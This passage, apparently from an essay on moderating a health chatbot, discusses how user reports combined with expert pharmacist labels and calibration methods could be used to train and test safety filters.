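A provider can avoid many of these problems by using reports to find new kinds of harm and having experts supply the labels for training. The evidence for this combination is indirect. Feedback helped expose a problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o update that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI quickly reversed the update, but this doesn't show that expert labels would then have produced a better filter.

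Experts don't have to label everything. *CleanRM* (2026) proposes using a small set of reliable labels to calibrate a much larger set of noisy ratings. It points out that a company usually can't work out from the ratings alone how often they are wrong, so the company needs some reliable labels however many users respond.

Where the outcome is missing, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using experts' judgements as labels in cases where the experts consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this approach in simulations with selective labels, and it performed best in every case except the one that represented its known weakness. However, experts can agree and still be wrong, and if pharmacists all relied on the same outdated guideline, the filter would learn its mistake from their labels.

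Suppose a parent reports that the health chatbot gave an adult dose for a toddler. A pharmacist would first confirm the error. The provider could then search for similar answers, including blocked ones, and have pharmacists label several hundred of them. It could train a new filter on those labels and run it for a week before letting it block anything. The parent's report would start this process without deciding how the filter treats any other answer.
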